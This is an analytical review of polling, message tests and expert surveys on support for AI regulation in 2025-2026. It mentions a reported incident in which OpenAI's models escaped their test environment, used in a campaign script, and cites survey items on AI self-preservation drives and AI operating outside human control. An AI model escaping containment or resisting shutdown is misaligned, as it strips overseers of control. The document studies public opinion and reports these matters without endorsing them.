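Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), of the think tank RAND, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They offered respondents more choices than government or companies. First, they asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI that rivals or exceeds human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher, including 48% who answered 10.

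They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

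Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could equally mean that a respondent distrusts every institution on the list and might want nobody to run the technology at all. The two readings have very different implications for a ban, and we can't tell from the answers which one a respondent meant.

The question is also a poor guide to trust in regulators, because it is about operating AI systems rather than regulating them. Under a licensing regime, private firms would normally run the systems, and officials would decide whether to let them. A respondent who wanted such a regime might choose private firms, the US government or a public-private partnership.

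People who rated monitoring as more important tended to favor shared control, but they did not tend to reject the US government. With income, age, sex and views on competition with China held fixed, each extra point on the importance of monitoring was associated with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", 12% higher odds of choosing the US government, and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms.

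### Whether distrust lowers support for all rules

After 2024, Democrats' lack of confidence in the government rose by 20 points, while Republicans' fell by 9. If distrust of regulators made people oppose regulation in general, Democrats should have become less supportive of it. Yet in June 2026, support for drug-style review was still 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Democrats may also have become more worried about AI, which could have hidden a fall in support caused by distrust. But any effect of distrust was too weak to put Democrats behind Republicans.

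Trust in government may still have a small effect. In Bullock and colleagues' regressions, people who trusted government more were somewhat more supportive of slowdowns and bans, controlling for trust in companies and perceived danger. Responses to two AI Policy Institute questions about testing fit this pattern, though the questions also differed in the arguments they presented. In each party, 72% approved of requiring companies to run the tests themselves. Approval of testing by government experts was 16 points lower among Democrats (56%), who had less confidence in the government, and 7 points lower among Republicans (65%).

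### Whether distrust moves people towards bans or independent bodies

People who doubt officials' judgment might prefer a ban to licensing. Democrats, the less trusting party in 2026, were slightly more likely than Republicans to choose a temporary ban over mandatory standards (26% to 18%), but that gap is about the size of its margin of error. In 2023, Elsey and Moss found no difference between the parties in support for a pause, but in 2026 Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose a temporary ban over no regulation.

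The change is consistent with distrust pushing people towards bans. But Democrats are also more worried about AI than Republicans, and perceived risk predicts support for bans far better than trust in government does, so worry could account for the whole gap. To test whether distrust has its own effect, a pollster would have to ask people to choose between a ban and a licence, then compare the answers of those who see equal danger but trust the government to different degrees.

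The evidence for a shift towards independent bodies is slightly better. In Gallup's poll, more people support independent testing than government rule-making. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89% supported independent review before release and 80% supported federal power to block a risky system. But blocking a system is stricter than reviewing one, so some of the nine-point difference must reflect caution about the power to block, whoever holds it. These totals also don't show that the people who want independent experts are the ones who distrust government, since an expert panel may appeal to nearly everyone.

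Despite distrust of the federal government, few Americans want the states to lead on AI regulation instead. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52% wanted the federal government to lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government, by 57% to 47%, despite having less confidence in it. Most Americans still want states to have some role. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them act until Congress passes a law. These polls did not offer the courts as an alternative, so it is unclear whether people who distrust regulators would rather let victims sue.

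### Whether people simply distrust companies more

Distrust of regulators might have little effect on support for strict AI regulation because people distrust companies even more. More Americans told Pew they lacked confidence in the government (67%) than in companies (59%), which seems to contradict this. But Pew asked whether the government would be effective and whether companies would be responsible, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A person can also expect a company to behave fairly well and still want someone to check on it.

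When surveys compare government and companies directly, more people trust government. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,600 Americans conducted during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. More than half (56%) said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

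Some people who prefer government-led AI standards must not have much confidence in the government. In Pew's survey, at most 33% of adults had more than a little confidence in the government on AI, while 62% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred government-led standards. If the two samples represent similar people, at least 29% prefer these standards without having much confidence in the government, which is nearly half of everyone who prefers them.

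This explanation fits the evidence best, with one change. Americans think a regulator they doubt is better than a company that regulates itself, but they don't appear to distrust companies more in every respect. This preference helps explain why majorities want government rules. It does little to show whether people prefer a pause, a licence or a ban, because government would have to enforce all three.

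### The suspicion that rules favour large companies

Distrust of companies could also make people suspicious of regulation. Critics of licensing argue that large AI companies welcome it because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot. Someone who distrusts these companies and accepts this argument has a reason to oppose licences.

Verasight asked Americans about the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry. 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15% saw both motives equally. A third said they did not know enough to judge.

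Rules can benefit companies by being too weak or by keeping competitors out, and the question did not distinguish between the two. Someone who thinks the proposed rules are too weak would probably want stricter ones, while someone worried about competition might want no licence at all. The first view may well be more common, because most people who were suspicious of the companies' proposals still supported federal power. Since 80% of respondents favoured letting the government block a risky system, at least 23 of the 43 points must come from people who also supported that power.

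Those people may never have considered that blocking powers could protect large companies from competition. To find out whether this argument changes minds, researchers would need to present it to a random half of respondents and then ask everyone how much they support a licence and a ban. If the argument persuades people because they distrust companies, it should reduce support for the licence more than for the ban, since a ban would stop the largest companies too.

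## Message tests by campaigners and pollsters

Campaigners have tested which warnings about AI are most likely to get people to act. Extinction tends to come last, while jobs and children do much better. Most message tests measure something other than support for a rule, and the main ones do not show whether any warning makes people more likely to want a pause, a licence or a ban. The results therefore do not necessarily contradict the survey finding that perceived risk predicts support for bans better than trust does.

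### Three kinds of test

The simplest method is to show people several messages and ask them to rate or rank them. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank with its own views on technology and family life, asked US voters how much they agreed with public figures' statements about AI. A high rating shows that people like a message, but many of them may already have agreed with it.

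In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see their reaction to each sentence. This is a good way to find lines that put off part of an audience. *UK Compass* describes a real-time test of five policy messages in which only one, about reining in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to both Green and Reform UK voters, who disagree about most things. But a dial records approval of what the speaker has just said, and doesn't show whether a listener has changed their mind about a policy.

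A randomised test compares people who see a message with a control group that does not. Only this method measures a change in policy support, and only when one of the questions is about policy.

### What people say would make them act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans rank 18 messages on October 20–21, 2025. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They want to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI.

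The test used three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the best and the worst. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative.

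This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, each message's score is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Scores range from −1, for a message that everyone always picks as worst, to 1, for one that everyone always picks as best. A message that people pick equally often as best and worst scores 0. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the survey, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences between scores.

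Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that inflation and living costs made the threat to jobs feel immediate. Child safety is a concern in both parties, and people in focus groups kept mentioning two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

Existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

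Existential risk came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second from last in some other groups, although the paper's abstract states that it did worst "across all demographics". Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower the theme's average considerably. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and without that message the theme averaged zero. A better-written message about existential risk might have scored higher.

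Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So people don't seem to reject a message just because it describes a catastrophe. They may find it easier to imagine millions being killed by people with a weapon than by an AI system acting for its own reasons.

### What a ranking leaves out

MaxDiff shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores balance out around zero. Some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people to act. Suppose a jobs message would get 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and an extinction message would get 11. If everyone correctly sensed the difference and compared only those two, jobs would score 1 and extinction −1.

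People may also misjudge what would move them. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This complicates the result for the theme that came first.

A field experiment on climate activism had a similar result. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), researchers working with Extinction Rebellion UK showed more than 350,000 Facebook users different advertisements for local climate events, and the message people had said would motivate them was not the one that worked.

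Trippenbach and colleagues therefore measured which messages people thought would make them act, not concern about AI or support for a rule. They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to measures that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as compulsory testing before release and independent audits. They also accept that such a campaign could get no further than age restrictions on chatbots.

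### Randomised tests that measured something else

Extinction also came last in a randomised British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with other harms, reports that 3,467 adults took part in March 2026. They read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act, which scored 100 for environmental harms, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. These scores are probably relative, since the highest is exactly 100, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

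More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is a closer measure of policy support than anything in the MaxDiff study, but the total doesn't show which harm led people to sign. Signers may also want regulation without wanting a pause or a ban.

In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to divide participants among eight conditions and measure both intentions and actions. The proposal does not mention a control group. Without one, a trial can rank the harms but cannot show whether reading about extinction makes people more willing to act, less willing, or neither. The organisation's recent funders listed in the proposal include the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Climate Emergency Fund.

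Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, has run by far the largest set of experiments. Its 2026 document *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* pools tests of more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos with a populist message about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

The document's sample video script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed job to anyone AI replaces, income protection up to $250,000, health care without premiums, and protection from losing one's home. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay. Because the script proposes no limit on building AI, and a viewer could like it for the health care alone, even a perfectly run test of the video would not measure support for strict regulation.

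ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the Blue Rose document "a Democratic Party messaging document". ITIF is a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. The label is a fair description of the experiments' purpose, since the firm scored the videos by how much they helped one party, but that doesn't make the document's poll figures wrong.

Some of the poll questions lean towards one answer, though. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 58% wanted the government to prioritise helping displaced workers, even if this limited technology companies' profits, while 20% preferred incentives for innovation, an option that included the words "while eliminating jobs in the US". The firm also tells its readers that talk of timelines and regulation misses the point for voters, but the document doesn't compare a video about jobs with one about a pause or a licence.

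### Building up to catastrophe

Campaigners can warn of both everyday harms and catastrophe in the same message. Engagious did this in a script it dial-tested on July 28–29 and August 13 and 20, 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The script that worked began with present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then described the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment. After that it covered future catastrophes, first those caused by people using AI to do terrible harm or gain power over others, then those caused by AI acting by itself. It ended with the six policies. Engagious had expected that starting with familiar complaints would make the later warnings more credible, but not that the script would also need a real incident.

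The tests do not show that the order mattered, because Engagious does not report trying the same arguments in a different order. It does not name a sponsor. It also gives no group sizes or dial scores, so readers cannot check its description of the attack's persuasive effect as "sizable".

Small changes in wording also affected people's reactions. The claim that AI is making people dumber did badly in July, because AI users didn't think it was making them dumber. In August the firm replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, slightly more so among liberals.

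Participants were unimpressed by an optimistic script written to oppose the safety message. They did not believe many of its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy. They also did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is some evidence that people doubt the industry's promises, but Engagious itself calls the script's arguments weak. The firm was looking for the best case for safeguards, so it may not have written the strongest opposing script.

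Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific measures but disliked the idea of "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Liberals also accepted the measures, though some feared that companies would ignore them or that government would enforce them incompetently. In these groups, distrust affected how people wanted rules described more than whether they accepted them.

Some conservative men worried instead that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so they were objecting to limits that applied to only one side. Polls about losing the lead to China don't quite capture this objection. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even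 when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result. Someone could accept that risk and still object to rules that China ignores.

### When readers judge their own change of mind

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested four texts in a pilot study reported in *Effective AI Outreach*. The 100 participants were 20 friends and family members and 80 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant read one text, with 25 people per text. To measure persuasion, Wilson then asked them whether the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their views on federal regulation.

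| Text | Average time on the survey | More concerned | More supportive of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' warnings | 1 min 37 s | 80% | 72% |
| AI that takes its goals too literally | 3 min 5 s | 72% | 76% |
| A child hiring an adult to run a company, as an analogy for training superintelligence | 3 min 11 s | 80% | 76% |
| A story about gradually losing control of AI | 4 min 11 s | 84% | 96% |

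On average, 80% said they had become more supportive of regulation and 1% said less. These figures almost certainly overstate how much the texts persuaded people. Three of the five answers were degrees of "more supportive" and one was "less supportive", so a person answering at random would report greater support 60% of the time. People who already wanted regulation may have chosen "more supportive" to express that existing view. Friends and family also had a reason to give encouraging answers.

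More careful methods find much smaller changes. In AI Impacts' main before-and-after poll, 20% of people raised their estimate of the risk. In Wilson's study, 79% said they had become more concerned and 2% said they had become less concerned. The two studies used different texts and questions, but Wilson's texts are unlikely to have been four times as persuasive.

A control group would have solved most of these problems. Wilson could have given another 100 people an article about gardening, then asked everyone whether they supported federal regulation of AI. If support were 70% in the control group and 74% among those who read about AI, the AI texts would have raised support by 4 points, even if 80% of their readers said they had become more supportive. Asking about current views instead of change would also have removed the lopsided answers.

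Wilson reports a "moderate impact" on concern, based on a Cohen's f of 0.228. But in this analysis, Cohen's f measures how much average concern differed between the four texts. It would be zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same large amount, or if none had changed it.

The differences between the texts were not statistically significant. The story did best, but one speaker in its debate calls for regulating all AI companies so that they move slowly and safely, and it shows firms releasing dangerous products to beat their rivals. Readers may have responded to this call or to the firms' behaviour. The text about literal goals, which gives the purest version of the misalignment argument, produced the least concern. That argument also ranked fairly low in AI Impacts' polls, but both studies were small.

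### A weak message and a strong predictor

Arguments about extinction can do badly in message tests even though perceived risk strongly predicts support for bans in regressions. This is because message tests measure how an average person reacts to an argument, while regressions compare people who hold a belief with people who do not.

A belief held by a minority can strongly predict support for a ban even if a message based on it scores badly. Suppose that 25 people in 100 think extinction from AI is likely, and that 80% of them want a ban, compared with 40% of the rest. This 40-point gap would make the belief a strong predictor. If those 25 always chose the extinction message as best and the other 75 always chose it as worst, its MaxDiff score would be (25 − 75) / 100, or −0.5, which would probably put it last.

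Individual responses to the MaxDiff survey could show whether such a minority exists, because its members would have repeatedly picked the existential risk messages as best. A pollster would have to add a question about bans to learn whether the same people want one.

A message about extinction may also have little effect because some people already fear extinction and others dismiss the idea after one sentence. The belief could then strongly affect support for regulation even though the message doesn't. Beliefs are not completely fixed, since Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. A randomised test that asked people about extinction beforehand could show whether a message works better on undecided people.

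The conflict may come partly from how researchers measure perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues' index has only one question about extinction, so it could also reflect worries about jobs and children, the themes that did best in the MaxDiff test. This is the easiest explanation to check because it needs no new survey. If the extinction question predicted support for a ban no better than the other questions did, the regressions would be consistent with the message tests.

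Supporting a ban in a survey also takes less effort than signing a petition or writing to a politician. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two large experiments in which people talked to AI chatbots about real British petitions or joined a control group. The researchers found no correlation between the conversations' effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour such as signing. A warning about extinction could therefore raise support for a ban without getting anyone to act, and a warning about jobs could do the reverse.

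Fear for jobs may not lead people to support strict regulation. They could instead demand retraining or a job guarantee like the one in Blue Rose's script. To test this, researchers would need to show each person a warning about jobs, a warning about extinction or no warning, then ask their views on a ban and offer them a petition for one. Hoes and Gilardi's data on petition signing and policy views would allow a rough version of this test.

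Some of the low scores probably also reflect how little people think about AI, since people are more likely to act on problems already on their minds. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a survey for the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues, although it was rising faster than any other. A poll question about banning superhuman AI briefly reminds people of the danger, so their belief in it can shape their answer even if they seldom think about it.

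The MaxDiff survey took place nine months before the Hugging Face attack. Repeating it with the same 18 messages would show whether existential risk has since moved up the ranking. But the scores are relative, so they would not change if people had become equally more worried about all six themes.

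## Surveys of AI experts and public officials

AI experts who think people can always switch off a misbehaving AI tend to want very capable AI soon, while those who doubt this are more likely to say it should never exist. The survey behind this finding was small, but it links scepticism about misalignment to preferences about how fast to build AI more directly than most public polls do. Among local officials in the United States, political party predicts views on AI policy much better than it predicts expectations of what AI will do.

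Experts are worth surveying because they are more likely than the public to have a definite view of AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard that classed 29% of AI scientists as ambiguous about AI's risks and benefits, compared with 46% of the public. Officials are worth surveying because they decide on the rules or influence the people who do.

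A definite view can still be wrong or change quickly. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

### Whether AI is a tool or an agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a survey of 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey and that Field took part in.

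Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also said when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
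|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
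| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that humans could switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to try to preserve themselves and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first cluster is close to misalignment scepticism, and the second is close to its opposite.

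Respondents' technical beliefs also varied with their preferences about AGI. Field found that those who wanted AGI as fast as possible averaged 3.4 on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who would never build it averaged 1.8. The two groups differed in a similar way on other technical beliefs.

Timeline scepticism was also common, but it may matter less to these preferences. Field drew a network of the most strongly correlated answers, which included the preferred date for AGI and five statements about AI's goals, control and danger. The network did not include the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, although Field describes that belief as highly correlated with others. That statement also combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, since someone may think AGI is decades away but still worth worrying about.

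The survey is too small to support firm conclusions. The published shares of academics, industry staff and safety researchers are consistent with a total of 86 respondents, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers. The safety researchers held much stronger views than everyone else and mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", so they could account for much of the correlations. People with strong interest in AI safety, for or against, may also have been more likely to respond.

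Field did not ask about regulation, and people's views on building AGI may not predict their views on regulating it. Someone who would never build AGI may distrust any government that tried to ban it, while others may want AGI soon but still support licensing for developers.

### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

Many of these experts knew little about AI safety research. Among them, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low. A third knew little or nothing about the alignment problem, the challenge of preventing misalignment.

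Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only 20 to 25 people knew the term well, so the 15% is three or four people. If all eight safety researchers were in that group, leaving them out would raise the figure to between a fifth and a quarter.

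Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance. The worry may also come before the knowledge, since people who fear losing control of AI have more reason to read about it or make it their career. At least 14% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge even though they knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, so people don't need to know the technical term to hold the belief.

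The survey included a small experiment that could have tested this explanation. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that dealt mostly with other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the baseline

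Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect. Even the most alarming text produced much the same response as the baseline. Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to shift.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference between two texts would be about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Asking the same people before and after they read makes the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to detect a change as small as the 0.28 points that Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines produced among the public. Participants also read for only a few minutes, which is a weak substitute for knowing a body of research.

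### Researchers who expect AGI and want it faster

In a much larger survey, O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, collected in summer 2024. Of these, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were significantly more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. We would expect the opposite if scepticism about AGI timelines made people relaxed about regulation.

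Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more worried about losing control. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, 5% of them mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. Believing in AGI may therefore make researchers both more excited and more afraid. If excitement makes them want faster development and fear makes them want slower development, the overall link between expecting AGI and wanting speed hides an effect of fear. O'Donovan and colleagues could check this by comparing researchers who think AGI is inevitable but worry about it to different degrees.

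People who consider AGI inevitable may not expect it soon, and the researchers did not define AGI. Someone who disagrees that AI should be developed as quickly as possible may want only a little more care rather than a pause or a ban.

People can also favor caution without expecting AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% held both views.

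Few researchers named extinction as their greatest worry. Existential risk made up 3.4% of answers, and alignment and control made up 4.0%, compared with 10.6% for malicious use. Worries about companies were at least as common as worries about control, with 3.9% mentioning the concentration of power, 3.2% the profit motive and 2.1% the conduct of technology companies. Most researchers also thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects.

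O'Donovan and colleagues take the low figure for existential risk as a sign that the risk gets too much attention, but people can also worry about risks they don't rank first. Kestin and Soares report that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%, and the average was 16.2%. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance, want strict rules because of it, and still worry most about misinformation.

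In May and June 2026, forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chances of various harms under specific scenarios for AI progress. This format could help separate beliefs about timelines from beliefs about danger, because it shows how much more dangerous the forecasters think AI would be if it advanced quickly. They also estimated the chance that a major government will restrict the release of a model. Asking whether governments *should* do so would connect both beliefs to a policy.

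### High estimates of danger, moderate views on speed

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asked them about AI timelines, danger and the pace of development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause, paid for the survey.

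The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. A quarter of respondents put the chance at 15% or below, and another quarter put it at 75% or above.

Despite these high estimates, most respondents did not favour safety over speed. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 12% strongly prioritised safety. Yet 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least 55% gave a chance that high without favouring safety. By the same arithmetic, at least 48% expected human-level AI by 2035 without favouring safety.

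So neither belief is enough by itself to make these practitioners want a slowdown. Many of them may fear that a rival would take the lead, which would fit with their ranking adversaries' misuse of AI as the top threat. Those with the highest estimates of danger may still have been much keener on safety than the rest, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report that comparison. The data would allow it, but with only about 28 people in each of the top and bottom quarters, a gap in support of less than about 26 points could easily be due to chance.

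The practitioners were also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for AI leadership. Of the 56 who gave a definite answer and also estimated the risk, 45% put the risk above the level they considered acceptable and 16% put it in the same range. IST highlights the combined 61%, which represents about 34 people, and the calculation leaves out half of the sample.

Two of IST's summaries overstate the results. The press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) presents the median probability of 33% as the share of respondents who expected AI to escape control. It also states that 93% of those who answered the cybersecurity questions favoured mandatory regulation. In the full results, 93% of 42 people favoured some kind of standard, and 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. *What 111 National Security Practitioners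 and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), written by the lead author, calls respondents "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control, which a median of 33% does not support.

Like the public, these practitioners wanted government safeguards but had doubts about the government. Many wrote that officials lack the expertise to test AI systems and therefore depend on what companies tell them. The respondents proposed building that expertise, and they rated testing and evaluation as the most effective protection against catastrophe. They were recruited through IST's professional networks and probably take AI more seriously than most officials do. The survey closed on July 15, 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

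### Party and policy among local officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 different ones in 2023, after it. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

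The rise is statistically solid, and a change in the party mix cannot explain it, because the 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans. It is less certain that the gap between the parties narrowed. In a simple calculation from the percentages, the rise was 16 points larger among Republicans than among Democrats, with a margin of error of about 11 points. But Hatz and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties' trends in a stricter analysis that used the full five-point scale and corrected for multiple comparisons. Democrats also started higher, which left them less room to rise.

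With age, education, gender and other factors held fixed, officials' party affiliation significantly predicted their answers to 14 of the 16 policy questions, but only two of the 17 questions about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050. Republicans and Democrats gave similar forecasts for surveillance, misinformation and jobs but disagreed about policy.

Some of that disagreement has little to do with AI, because the policies included higher corporate taxes, a stronger safety net and a universal basic income, on which the parties would differ anyway. But Republicans were also less supportive of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

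Hatz and colleagues also directly tested whether respondents who expected fewer benefits from AI were more likely to support regulation. They found no significant link, whether the benefits were local, national or in areas such as health and innovation. However, their measures did not cover harms such as surveillance and international conflict, so fear of those harms could still predict support.

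Support for regulation rose by 18 points, while officials' expectations about specific effects up to 2050 hardly changed. However, the share expecting a negative overall impact up to 2100 rose from 35% to 55%. General pessimism, rather than any particular fear, may have increased support for regulation, or the sudden attention to AI may have increased both pessimism and support. Because different officials took part each year, the survey cannot show whether the people who became more pessimistic were the ones who changed their minds about regulation.

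Voters in 2026 were less divided by party on some questions. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the parties differed by only five points on mandatory standards. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little. But the party gap among voters was wider on a temporary ban. Because the officials answered a different question three years earlier, these surveys can't show whether officials are more partisan than the people they represent.

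Local officials' answers are also weak evidence about support for strict regulation. None of the questions covered a pause, a licence or a ban on advanced AI. Most officials did not expect to make decisions about AI within a few years, and only 30% felt well enough informed to do so.

### What is known about Congress

There is less survey evidence on people closer to federal lawmaking. A CNCT Capitol Pulse poll of congressional aides found that 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Only 37% backed the Trump administration's preference for federal rules alone, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. Aides from the two parties largely agreed. But the question was about which level of government should regulate AI, so an aide who chose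 both could still want light regulation.

*What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to research what every member of Congress had said about AI, and a second to score how seriously each member took AGI, how concerned they were about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. Comparing those scores with support for the Sanders–Casar ban or Schiff's licensing bill would show which stated beliefs go with support for strict regulation. It would still be hard to tell whether the belief or the policy position came first, because a politician who has decided to back a ban has a strong reason to talk about extinction.
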